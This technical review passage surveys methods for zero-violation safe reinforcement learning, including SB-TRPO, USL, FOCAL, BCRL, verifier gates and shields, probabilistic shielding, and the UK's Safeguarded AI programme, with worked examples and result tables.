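Another group of researchers thinks the main fault is limiting the total rather than the amount at each step. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) survey methods that constrain the agent at every state it visits. They call such constraints essential for driving and for robots that handle objects. Zhang and colleagues agree that a limit at each step is necessary to prevent accidents.

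In its simplest form, the *state-wise* limit requires the expected cost at each step to be at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)d$, an agent that meets it also keeps its discounted total within $d$, because

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = d.$$

The reverse doesn't hold, since an agent can meet the limit on the total and still concentrate its cost in a few steps. The state-wise rule is therefore stricter, but with $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, which still allows the agent to be unsafe on a quarter of its steps.

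Looking at one step at a time also has a practical flaw. A racing car heading for an obstacle at full speed may be safe on this step and the next, and by the time the cost appears no single action can prevent the crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost from every step onwards:

$$Q_c(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} c_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t, a_t\right] \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

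They use $\delta = 0.1$ on all their tasks, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, this rules out any action that is certain to cause a violation within the next 229 steps. It still allows an action with a 10% chance of an immediate violation if the agent is safe afterwards. It also allows a constant, unpredictable risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, or about one unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode. That is far less than 25 but not zero, because the rule still averages over chance outcomes.

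Zhang and colleagues' method, USL, sometimes exceeded this limit. In their Safety Gym task, its final policy was unsafe on 1.49% of steps, about 15 times that constant rate, and earned less than half the return of an agent trained without constraints. They attribute such failures partly to errors in what the agent learns from samples, including its estimate of future cost. Of their six tasks, only cart-pole balancing ended with a measured rate of 0.00%, and 1.77% of the steps during its training were still unsafe. Zhang and colleagues accept unsafe steps during training because they aim only for a safe final policy. They associate violation-free training with methods that start with a known model or a carefully designed safety function.

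## What happens when the budget is set to zero?

Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing algorithms with the cost limit set to 0, alongside SB-TRPO, a method they designed for that limit. They used seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five were level 2 Circle, Push and Goal tasks with the Point or Car robot, and in the other two, a Hopper or Swimmer robot had to move forwards without exceeding a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds.

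### Counting violation-free episodes

An average cost doesn't show how many episodes were violation-free, so Wagner and colleagues added two measures. If $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the return and cost of episode $i$, and there are $N$ episodes, then

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[C_i=0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0],$$

where $\mathbf 1[C_i=0]$ is 1 for a violation-free episode and 0 for any other. The safety probability is therefore the share of violation-free episodes. The safe reward is the "safe return" in the earlier comparison of limits 0 and 15.

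Counting an unsafe episode as zero penalizes the agent only if its return would otherwise have been positive. The Goal tasks reward the robot for moving towards the goal and penalize it for moving away, so returns can be negative. An agent that averages −2.5 improves its safe return whenever it hits something. A robot that never moved would score higher, at about 0.

### Why existing algorithms struggle at zero

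When the limit is zero, a Lagrangian method can raise its penalty coefficient $\lambda$ but never lower it, because the cost can't fall below the limit. Suppose $\lambda$ has a learning rate of 0.01 and the average cost has dropped from 75 to 5. Each update would lower $\lambda$ by 0.2 if the limit were 25, but with a limit of 0 it raises $\lambda$ by 0.05, adding to the increases from when the cost was higher.

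If $\lambda$ is too low for most of training, the agent stays unsafe. If $\lambda$ overshoots, the agent becomes too cautious and nothing brings the penalty back down. Both happened in the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot, where PPO-Lagrangian finished with a return of 2.8 and an average cost of 42, and TRPO-Lagrangian with a return of 0.11 and a cost of 17. The PID version has terms that can shrink as the cost falls, but nothing brings its accumulated term back down either, and it finished with a return of −2.3 and a cost of 17.

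CPO fails with a limit of 0 because of its *recovery* updates, which reduce cost and ignore return. CPO makes these updates when no permitted update would meet the limit. A limit of 25 allows some unsafe steps before CPO needs to recover, but with a limit of 0, a single unsafe step in a batch of 20,000 puts the estimated cost over the limit, so CPO can spend most of its training in recovery.

Wagner and colleagues show with a small example that this can permanently lower the return. An agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and earns a reward and the other may incur a cost. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But while the agent still sometimes picks the unsafe action there, entering less often always reduces cost, so CPO never raises the probability of entering. If the agent starts by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half the best possible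 return.

Their measurements fit this explanation. In the Circle task with the Car robot, most updates by CPO and its relative C-TRPO were at right angles to the direction that increases return fastest, or pointed away from it. In videos, the trained agents shuffle back and forth near the centre of the circle, where they rarely cross the boundary.

### How SB-TRPO works

SB-TRPO has no separate recovery phase. At each update it works out how far the cost could fall within the trust region, requires a fixed fraction $\beta$ of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase return:

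$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr), \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within reach. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest within reach is 16, then $\beta = 0.75$ requires a cost of at most 17, while $\beta = 1$ requires 16, as CPO's recovery step does. In practice, the algorithm calculates the best step for return and the best step for cost, then blends them. Wagner and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states and actions and each update is solved exactly, the cost converges to the lowest possible value. For $\beta$ below 1, the return also converges to the best available at that cost. The proof doesn't cover the experiments, which use neural networks and estimates from samples.

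### Results with a limit of zero

The main experiments used $\beta = 0.75$ on every task. The table compares SB-TRPO with C-TRPO, which had the largest share of violation-free episodes on both Goal tasks.

| Task | SB-TRPO: violation-free episodes | SB-TRPO: safe return | SB-TRPO: average cost | C-TRPO: violation-free episodes | C-TRPO: safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper speed limit | 100% | 860 | 0.00028 | 100% | 4.2 |
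| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 97% | 0.54 |
| Swimmer speed limit | 98% | 48 | 0.87 | 97% | −18 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 8.0 | 83% | −1.4 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 14 | 88% | −1.2 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 18 | 88% | −2.2 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 18 | 89% | −1.9 |

The first three tasks come close to zero violations, though the 100% for SB-TRPO on Hopper is rounded, since its average cost is slightly above zero. Other methods did better than SB-TRPO on some of them. On Hopper, CPO had a measured cost of 0.0 and a slightly higher safe return of 880. On Swimmer, P3O earned more than twice SB-TRPO's return at about a quarter of its cost.

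On the Push and Goal tasks, between a fifth and a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation. C-TRPO's episodes were safer, but its returns were negative, which is worse than a robot would score by standing still. An algorithm called CUP earned a return of 7.2 on Point Goal, three times SB-TRPO's 2.4, but its average cost was 110 and only 15% of its episodes were violation-free. CUP's cost limit was also zero, so setting the limit to zero doesn't ensure that an algorithm gets close to it.

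SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian look equally safe on Point Goal under the usual scoring, with average costs of 18 and 17 that would both pass Safety-Gymnasium's usual limit of 25. Nearly a third of SB-TRPO's episodes were unsafe, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 79% of its episodes violation-free, but its unsafe episodes were worse.

Safe return has the opposite weakness, because it can favour an agent that is unsafe more often. Wagner and colleagues also tested a version of SB-TRPO that estimates advantages with a learned predictor. On Car Goal, with the same $\beta$, this version had a safe return of 5.9 and kept 40% of episodes violation-free, compared with 1.4 and 66% for the main version. A contest that ranked entries by safe return alone would place the learned-predictor version first, even though it violates constraints in 60% of episodes. Wagner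 and colleagues partly guard against this by crediting a method with the best safe return only if at least half its episodes are violation-free.

The comparison with the other algorithms also favours SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues chose $\beta$ after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, but ran the baselines with a software library's default settings, changing only the cost limit. Since Lagrangian methods are so sensitive to the starting penalty, tuning might have helped them.

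### The same algorithms with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the baselines with a limit of 15 on four tasks. As on Circle, the agents became much less safe on Swimmer, where none of the four kept more than 1% of episodes violation-free. Point Goal looks different:

| Algorithm on Point Goal | Violation-free episodes, limit 0 | Violation-free episodes, limit 15 | Safe return, limit 0 | Safe return, limit 15 |
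|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 82% | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| CPO | 86% | 69% | −1.3 | 0.29 |
| RCPO | 85% | 71% | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | 66% | −2.2 | 1.2 |

Wagner and colleagues describe the reward gains on the harder tasks as modest. But C-TRPO improves from worse than useless to nearly as good as SB-TRPO, which has a safe return of 1.6 and 68% violation-free episodes. Each safe return has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two methods are hard to tell apart on this task. SB-TRPO's advantage is clearer on Point Push, where it kept 79% of episodes violation-free. With a limit of 15, the four older algorithms reached similar safe returns there but kept only 58% to 64% of episodes violation-free.

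The same limit has different effects because tasks differ in how much violation an agent needs while it learns. Wagner and colleagues put that amount at an average cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the Circle and speed-limit tasks. A limit of 15 is therefore tight for Point Goal but very loose for Swimmer, where an agent can gain speed by committing violations up to the limit in every episode. SB-TRPO's practical advantage is that one value of $\beta$ worked on all seven tasks, whereas a positive limit would need adjusting for each.

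### Correcting each action with a learned estimate

USL, which Zhang and colleagues designed to produce a safe final policy, has two stages. First, a neural network proposes an action. The second stage then adjusts that action in up to 20 small steps, each lowering a learned estimate of future cost, and stops early if the estimate is within the limit.

USL needs both stages. On a task where a four-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, the network alone was unsafe on 5.05% of steps. The correction alone was unsafe on 38.87%, because it started from actions too far from any safe one. With both, the rate was 0.63% on this task and 0.17% on two others, one with a quadrotor and one with a robot arm. Even 0.17% would be nearly two unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

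Keswani and colleagues use a learned estimate to reject actions instead of adjusting them. For each state $s$, their method FOCAL estimates

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t} h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is −1 in a safe state and 25 in an unsafe one. Taking the maximum over time means that a single future violation makes the value positive, however safe the rest of the episode is. A state with a value of zero or less is one from which some policy can avoid every violation. When it has to act, FOCAL generates several candidate actions (16 in one set of tests), discards those with a positive estimate, and takes the one with the highest expected return. If no candidate passes, it takes the least dangerous.

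This is formally a hard constraint, but the estimate comes from a limited set of recordings. Keswani and colleagues state that the filtering reduces violations without eliminating them. FOCAL's cost was 0.00 on 10 of 26 tasks, while FISOR, an earlier method that also estimates which states are still safe, reached 0.00 on 7. FOCAL's zeros were all on running, circling and speed-limit tasks. On the four Goal and Button tasks, its average cost was between 6.5 and 9.1 per episode, and on the two Button tasks its return was about zero. SB-TRPO, too, came close to zero cost only on the circling and speed-limit tasks.

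The 0.00 is also a rounded average. Each score is the average cost divided by a limit, which is 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. If 60 test episodes contained only one step with a cost of 1, and no other costs, the score would be less than 0.002 and would round to 0.00.

### Survival in place of a cost total

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) replaces the cost total with a probability of survival. After each step the agent "survives" with probability

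$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c},$$

where $c$ is the size of any violation on that step and $\lambda$ sets how severely violations count. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a violation of size 1 removes about 18% of the value of everything that follows. The formal constraint is that the agent should survive until a randomly chosen time with at least a given probability $\rho$.

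As $\lambda$ grows, any violation becomes fatal, and the survival probability approaches the probability of reaching that random time without a violation. But $\rho$ must be below 1, so the constraint always tolerates some failure. The paper claims no hard guarantee, because the method discourages dangerous actions but doesn't forbid them.

Its main experiments trained simulated humanoids to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footstep. The average violation per step fell close to zero. In a separate test on a humanoid with 22 muscles, the violation averaged 0.08 on a normalised scale over the last 5 million training steps. Removing the goal of saving effort, so that this humanoid trained only to survive, raised the violation to 0.11 and left the survival rate almost unchanged.

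In Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal task, neither of the paper's two algorithms met the usual cost limit of 25 after 1 million steps. One met it after 3 million, but its average cost of 23.3 was still well above zero.

### Reachability with a budget

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, start from the same idea as FOCAL, which is to work out from recordings which actions still leave a safe way forward. They then extend it to positive budgets. Their method, BCRL, estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and allows the action only if this is within the remaining budget $\delta$. After each step it updates the budget to

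$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the new state.

This rule keeps the average cost over episodes within the budget, but a single episode can exceed it. Suppose $\gamma$ is almost 1, the budget is 5, and an action has no immediate cost but leads with equal probability to a state whose lowest expected cost is 0 or one where it is 10. The action's $Q_C^*$ is 5, so BCRL allows it. The budget then becomes 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, so the agent gets a larger budget after bad luck.

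If the starting budget is 0 and the estimates are exact, the rule becomes a hard constraint, because it allows only actions after which the expected future cost can still be zero. But the guarantee assumes that the starting budget is at least the lowest expected cost averaged over starting states, so with a budget of 0, every possible starting state must have some policy that avoids all violations.

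Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL with positive cost limits, which it met on all 38 DSRL tasks, with an average normalised cost of 0.57 on the Safety-Gymnasium ones. They also trained it on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the busiest traffic, BCRL had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination 88% of the time. Another method had a rate of 11% but never reached the destination.

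### What each "zero" covers

None of these results shows an agent that learned from scratch without any unsafe steps. The safety figures also measure different things:

| Method | What the safety figure measures | Unsafe steps while learning | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | Share of violation-free episodes, and average cost, at the end of training | Not scored | Five training runs; average cost covers the latest 50 episodes |
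| USL | Share of unsafe steps under the final policy | 0.63% to 5.36% of steps, depending on the task | Five training runs |
| Survival-based walking | Average size of violations per step | Fell during training | Three training runs, ten episodes at each check |
| FOCAL and FISOR | Average cost of the final policy, relative to a limit | None by the agent, but the recordings contain some | Three training runs of 20 episodes |
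| BCRL on DSRL | Average cost of the final policy, relative to a limit | None by the agent, but the recordings contain some | 20 episodes for each of three runs and three limits |

With samples this small, even a perfect score leaves room for rare violations.

### Did the learner fail, or was the layout impossible?

Safety-Gymnasium places obstacles at random, so some layouts might make a violation unavoidable. Wagner and colleagues did not check whether each layout had a safe solution. They blame the remaining failures partly on the lack of any cost for near misses and partly on noise in estimates from limited samples.

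All the algorithms faced layouts from the same random process, and C-TRPO avoided violations in 88% of Point Goal episodes. Violations were therefore unavoidable in at most about 12% of layouts, allowing for sampling error. SB-TRPO had violations in 32% of episodes, so another policy could have avoided them in at least about 20% of all episodes.

The true share of impossible layouts may be much lower. In the Goal task, the hazards and vases do not move by themselves, so a robot that starts clear of them can stay safe by standing still. A layout would be impossible only if the robot started in a hazard or too close to one.

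Other details suggest that the learner is at fault. On a Button task, SB-TRPO was still improving in both safety and return when Wagner and colleagues extended training by 125%. The policies also choose actions with the same amount of randomness in every state, so a robot can't become more precise as it approaches a hazard. A policy that always took its average action might have fewer accidents.

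It is harder to tell how many layouts allow a robot to stay safe and also do the task well. C-TRPO's episodes don't settle this, because its agents stayed safe partly by avoiding the area where the goals were. If hazards surround a goal, a safe robot has to give up on it, and a low return is the best possible result. Finding out whether the layout or the agent is responsible for a low return would require checking each starting layout for a safe route. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when deploying an SB-TRPO policy.

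## How does a verifier gate aim for zero violations?

Wagner and colleagues' advice to add separate safeguards leads to a design in which safety does not depend on what the agent has learned. A *verifier gate* sits between the agent and the environment and lets an action through only if it passes a check. Each time step goes like this:

1. The agent's policy proposes an action. The policy can be untrained or badly trained, because nothing relies on it being safe.
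2. The gate uses a model of the environment to work out where the action could lead, and compares the result with a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as safe.
3. If the action passes, the environment carries it out. If it fails, a trusted *fallback controller* acts instead, for example by braking.

The gate screens actions from the first step of training, so it aims to prevent the unsafe steps that other methods allow while the agent learns. USL and FOCAL also screen actions, but with learned estimates that can be wrong. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter requirement that the check must never accept an unsafe action, although it may refuse a safe one.

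### Why no violation can occur

Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough, because a crash may already be unavoidable from there. The gate therefore needs a smaller set of states, $V$, which are safe now and from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe for the rest of the episode. If $R(s,a)$ is the set of all states that action $a$ could lead to from state $s$, the gate accepts the action only if

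$$R(s,a) \subseteq V.$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the episode starts in $V$. If the gate accepts the agent's action, the next state is in $V$, because the gate has checked every state the action could lead to. If the gate rejects the action, the fallback controller acts, and the next state is still in $V$, because $V$ contains only states from which the fallback succeeds. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Every state in $V$ is safe, so the episode contains no violation.

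This argument doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it holds even if the policy picks actions at random or is designed to crash.

### A car and a wall

In an invented example, a car is driving towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. Its speed is 4 metres per second, it can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and it chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller brakes as hard as possible. If the car is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and the agent proposes acceleration $a$, the gate has to check that

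$$x + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2 + \frac{(v + a\,\Delta t)^2}{2b} \le 10,$$

where $\Delta t$ is 0.1 seconds and $b$ is the braking power. The first three terms give the car's position after the action, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose the agent proposes full acceleration at 5.0 metres. The car would move 0.41 metres during the step and reach 4.2 metres per second, and it would then need 4.41 metres to stop. It could stop at 9.82 metres, so the gate accepts the action. If the agent proposed the same action at 5.3 metres, the car could not stop before 10.12 metres. The gate therefore rejects the action, and the fallback controller brings the car to rest at 9.3 metres.

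Now suppose that worn brakes deliver only 1.8 m/s², while the gate's model still uses 2 m/s². The gate accepts full acceleration at 5.0 metres as before, but after that step the car needs 4.9 metres to stop, which would take it to about 10.3 metres. The gate refuses further acceleration on the next step, but the car can no longer stop in time. It hits the wall at roughly 1 metre per second. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only if the brakes deliver the 2 m/s² in the model.

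A designer who knows that the braking power is between 1.8 and 2 can set the gate to assume the worst case, 1.8. The gate will then block full acceleration from 4.69 metres onwards instead of 5.18, and the car will stop in time wherever in that range the true value lies.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues sort gates by what happens to an action that fails the check. At 5.3 metres, with good brakes, the gate would accept any acceleration from −2 to about 1.44 m/s². If the agent wants 2, the possible outcomes are:

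| Method | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Replacement with the fallback | It brakes at 2 m/s². |
| Replacement with a random safe action | It takes any value from −2 to 1.44. |
| Projection | It accelerates at 1.44, the permitted value closest to the agent's choice. |
| Masking | The agent never proposes 2, because it can choose only from the permitted range. |

Projection changes the agent's choice the least, but it leaves the car no margin. After accelerating at 1.44, the car can stop only by braking at full power from the next step onwards. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left the agent with very few permitted actions. Small numerical errors could also prevent the program that searches for the closest safe action from finding one, so projection still needs a fallback.

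Masking is simplest when the agent has a short list of actions. If it would accelerate with probability 0.6, coast with 0.3 and brake with 0.1, ruling out acceleration leaves coasting at 0.75 and braking at 0.25. Masking is harder when the actions form a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling all the agent's choices to fit a safe range, but that range must have the same centre as the original. For the car it would be −1.44 to 1.44, which rules out full braking.

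### Ways to check an action

One early kind of gate is the *shield*, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018 to enforce rules about sequences of events, such as "never enter the crossing until the light is green", written in a formal language called *linear temporal logic*. A program converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which part of the rule currently applies, and works out which actions could lead to a breach. The agent ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits small, discrete worlds such as grids.

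For a car or a drone, whose position and speed vary continuously, a program can calculate the set of all reachable states instead. The most general method, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, handles safe sets of any shape but becomes impractical above four state variables, and a drone flying in a vertical plane has six. Methods that describe the reachable states with simpler shapes scale much better.

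A *control barrier function* avoids calculating the whole reachable set at each step. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the set $V$ and zero at its edge. If the state changes at the rate $\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the gate accepts an action only if

$$\nabla h(s)\,\bigl(m(s) + b(s)\,a\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. (Krasowski and colleagues print the inequality without the minus sign, apparently by mistake, since $h$ would then have to keep rising even well inside the safe set.)

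For the car, a suitable $h$ is $10 - x - v^2/4$, the distance left over after braking to a stop. At 5.3 metres, $h$ is 0.7 and the condition becomes $-4 - 2a \ge -\alpha(0.7)$. With the cautious choice $\alpha(h) = h$, the car has to brake at 1.65 m/s² or more. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, it may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s², slightly more than the 1.44 that the exact calculation allows. If it does so for the full 0.1 seconds, it can no longer stop before 10.01 metres. The inequality guarantees safety only if it holds at every instant, so a controller that acts ten times a second needs an additional margin.

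The inequality is quick to check, but finding $h$ is often hard, particularly when obstacles move.

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal, stays safe throughout, and ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still. Like model predictive control, it replans after every action. If it finds no new plan, the system falls back on the rest of the previous one. The plan has to be long enough to reach such a state. To accept full acceleration from 4 metres per second, the car's filter has to plan 22 steps ahead, one for accelerating and 21 for braking.

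### Tests on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor at a target position. They trained five versions of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds. All the gates checked actions against the same precomputed set $V$, so the comparison is only between ways of correcting an action.

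No agent with a gate had a violation in either task. On the pendulum, agents without a gate had some violations during training but none in the final test. The quadrotor results differ much more. The table covers four of the five algorithms and gives the average reward after training, where values closer to zero are better. TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience. "Interventions" is the share of steps on which the gate changed the action, and "replacement" means a random safe action.

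| Algorithm | No gate: reward | No gate: violations | Replacement: reward | Replacement: interventions | Projection: reward | Projection: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |

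The paper does not define the unit of the violation figures, but values this close to 1 suggest a share of steps or episodes. In the first three rows, the gate improved both safety and reward. After 200,000 training steps, the agents without a gate had evidently not learned to hold the drone in place, while the gate kept the agents that had one near the target, where they could learn something useful.

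The last row better shows how much a gate lowers reward when the agent can manage without one. PPO with discrete actions learned to fly without violations on its own, and adding a gate lowered its reward slightly with replacement and severely with projection. Krasowski and colleagues partly remedied this by subtracting a penalty from the reward during training whenever the gate intervened. With the penalty and random replacement, this agent's reward recovered to −0.11 and the gate almost never intervened. Averaged over the algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection.

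The intervention rate also shows how much of the safety comes from the policy. After training with projection, SAC still needed correction on 52% of steps, so its lack of violations is weak evidence that the agent learned to act safely.

These results confirm that the gates work as proved, but they don't test what happens when the model is wrong, because the simulator drew its random disturbances from the same bounded range that the gates assumed.

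### Limiting the probability of a violation

No gate can rule out a violation if a disturbance can be arbitrarily large or an action can always go wrong. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead limits the probability of a violation. Its shield first calculates the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state. It then gives the agent a risk allowance $p$ for the episode, and with each action the agent has to divide its current allowance among the states that action could lead to.

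Suppose the allowance is 0.05 and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The agent could assign an allowance of 0.02 to A and 0.32 to B, because $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.32 = 0.05$. The shield permits this only if each state's allowance is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state at or below $p$, both during and after training.

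They tested allowances from 0.001 to 0.05 on small games, including a Pacman maze with more than 100,000 states. In one game, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and 4% of its moves go in a random direction. An allowance of zero could make the crossing impossible, since a random move next to the lava could put the agent in it. With an allowance of 0.01, the shielded agent learned to cross and earned nearly the maximum reward. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every game.

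A limit of 1% per episode still allows violations to accumulate over training. The bridge agent trained for 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, which makes at least 333 episodes, so the guarantee would permit three or more falls on average. If $p$ is zero, the method becomes almost the same as the original 2018 shield.

This shield needs the probability of each outcome that matters for safety. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the designer knows which outcomes are possible, and they estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. But an agent that is blocked from trying an action can't collect data to show that it was safe.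 The shield also counts only the risk from the current state onwards, so an agent can repeatedly take the maximum risk allowed and reach a state where no action meets the limit. The shield then permits the safest action available and others nearly as safe, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*ProSh* (2025) drops the need for a model and relies on a learned estimate of future cost. Its guarantee loosens with the error in that estimate, $\Delta$, by

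$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of only 0.01 adds 0.99 to the permitted cost, nearly a whole unsafe step if each one costs 1. The extra allowance shrinks to zero if training eliminates the error, but an agent is most likely to have large errors early on, when it also takes the most risks.

### "Guaranteed safe AI"

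*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same idea to AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than a drone controller. In this design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a *certificate*, a checkable argument that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof that no violation will occur or a reliable upper limit on the probability of one.

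"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing alone can't guarantee safety, because testers can miss a serious fault and the conditions of use can change. The paper ranks possible verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and a standard set of tests is at level 2. Level 9 is a sound limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. The paper has similar scales for specifications and world models. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can interpret to models formally derived from the laws of physics.

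One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Long episodes therefore need an extremely reliable model. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if the error probability is 1 in 100,000, but only 37% if it is 1 in 1,000.

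They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier may not be able to use a model that works inside a neural network. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes solving this problem a research goal and calls for learned models that can be formally analysed as well as predict accurately. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) points out that good prediction is not enough by itself, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the way an action is carried out.

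In the proposal's self-driving car example, the specification is a ranked set of rules, and the world model covers other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over with a shorter list of essential rules and weaker assumptions. Such a monitor could have detected the worn brakes in the earlier example, but only if the car had braked hard enough to reveal the fault before it needed full stopping power.

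### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, one of the proposal's lead authors, launched a programme to develop it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced that nine UK teams would work on the applications.

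The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA stopped selecting such a team and moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

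ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now targets cybersecurity first. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, although first-round projects will run to completion. The revised plan still lists a controller with a monitor and a backup as a possible later application, but the programme ends in 2027.

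Software is an easier place to start than robotics in one respect, because a proof about a program applies to the code that will run, whereas equations only approximate a robot. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

### What the guarantee rests on

The model has to cover everything the real system might do that matters for safety. Engineers can check that it covers all the behaviour they have recorded, but not behaviour they have never seen. A model can differ from the system even in simulation. Safe-control-gym gives controllers symbolic equations, but a separate physics engine, PyBullet, moves the drone. The equations and the engine can differ in how they treat effects such as drag or how they divide time into steps. A proof based on the equations applies to the simulated flight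 only if the gate's margins are at least as large as the difference.

The starting state must also be in $V$. In the 2022 drone contest, random starting positions put Ekuflie's drone too close to the edge of the arena in some runs, and no gate can guarantee safety from such a start. The gate also needs an accurate measurement of the state. If the car's sensor reads 5.0 metres when the true position is 5.2, full acceleration passes the check, but the car can no longer stop before 10.02 metres.

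A specification can also leave out some kinds of harm, deliberately or by mistake. Krasowski and colleagues explain that designers often settle for *passive* or *legal* safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others. A robot that has stopped in a corridor is passively safe even if somebody runs into it, but a benchmark that counts every collision would record a violation.

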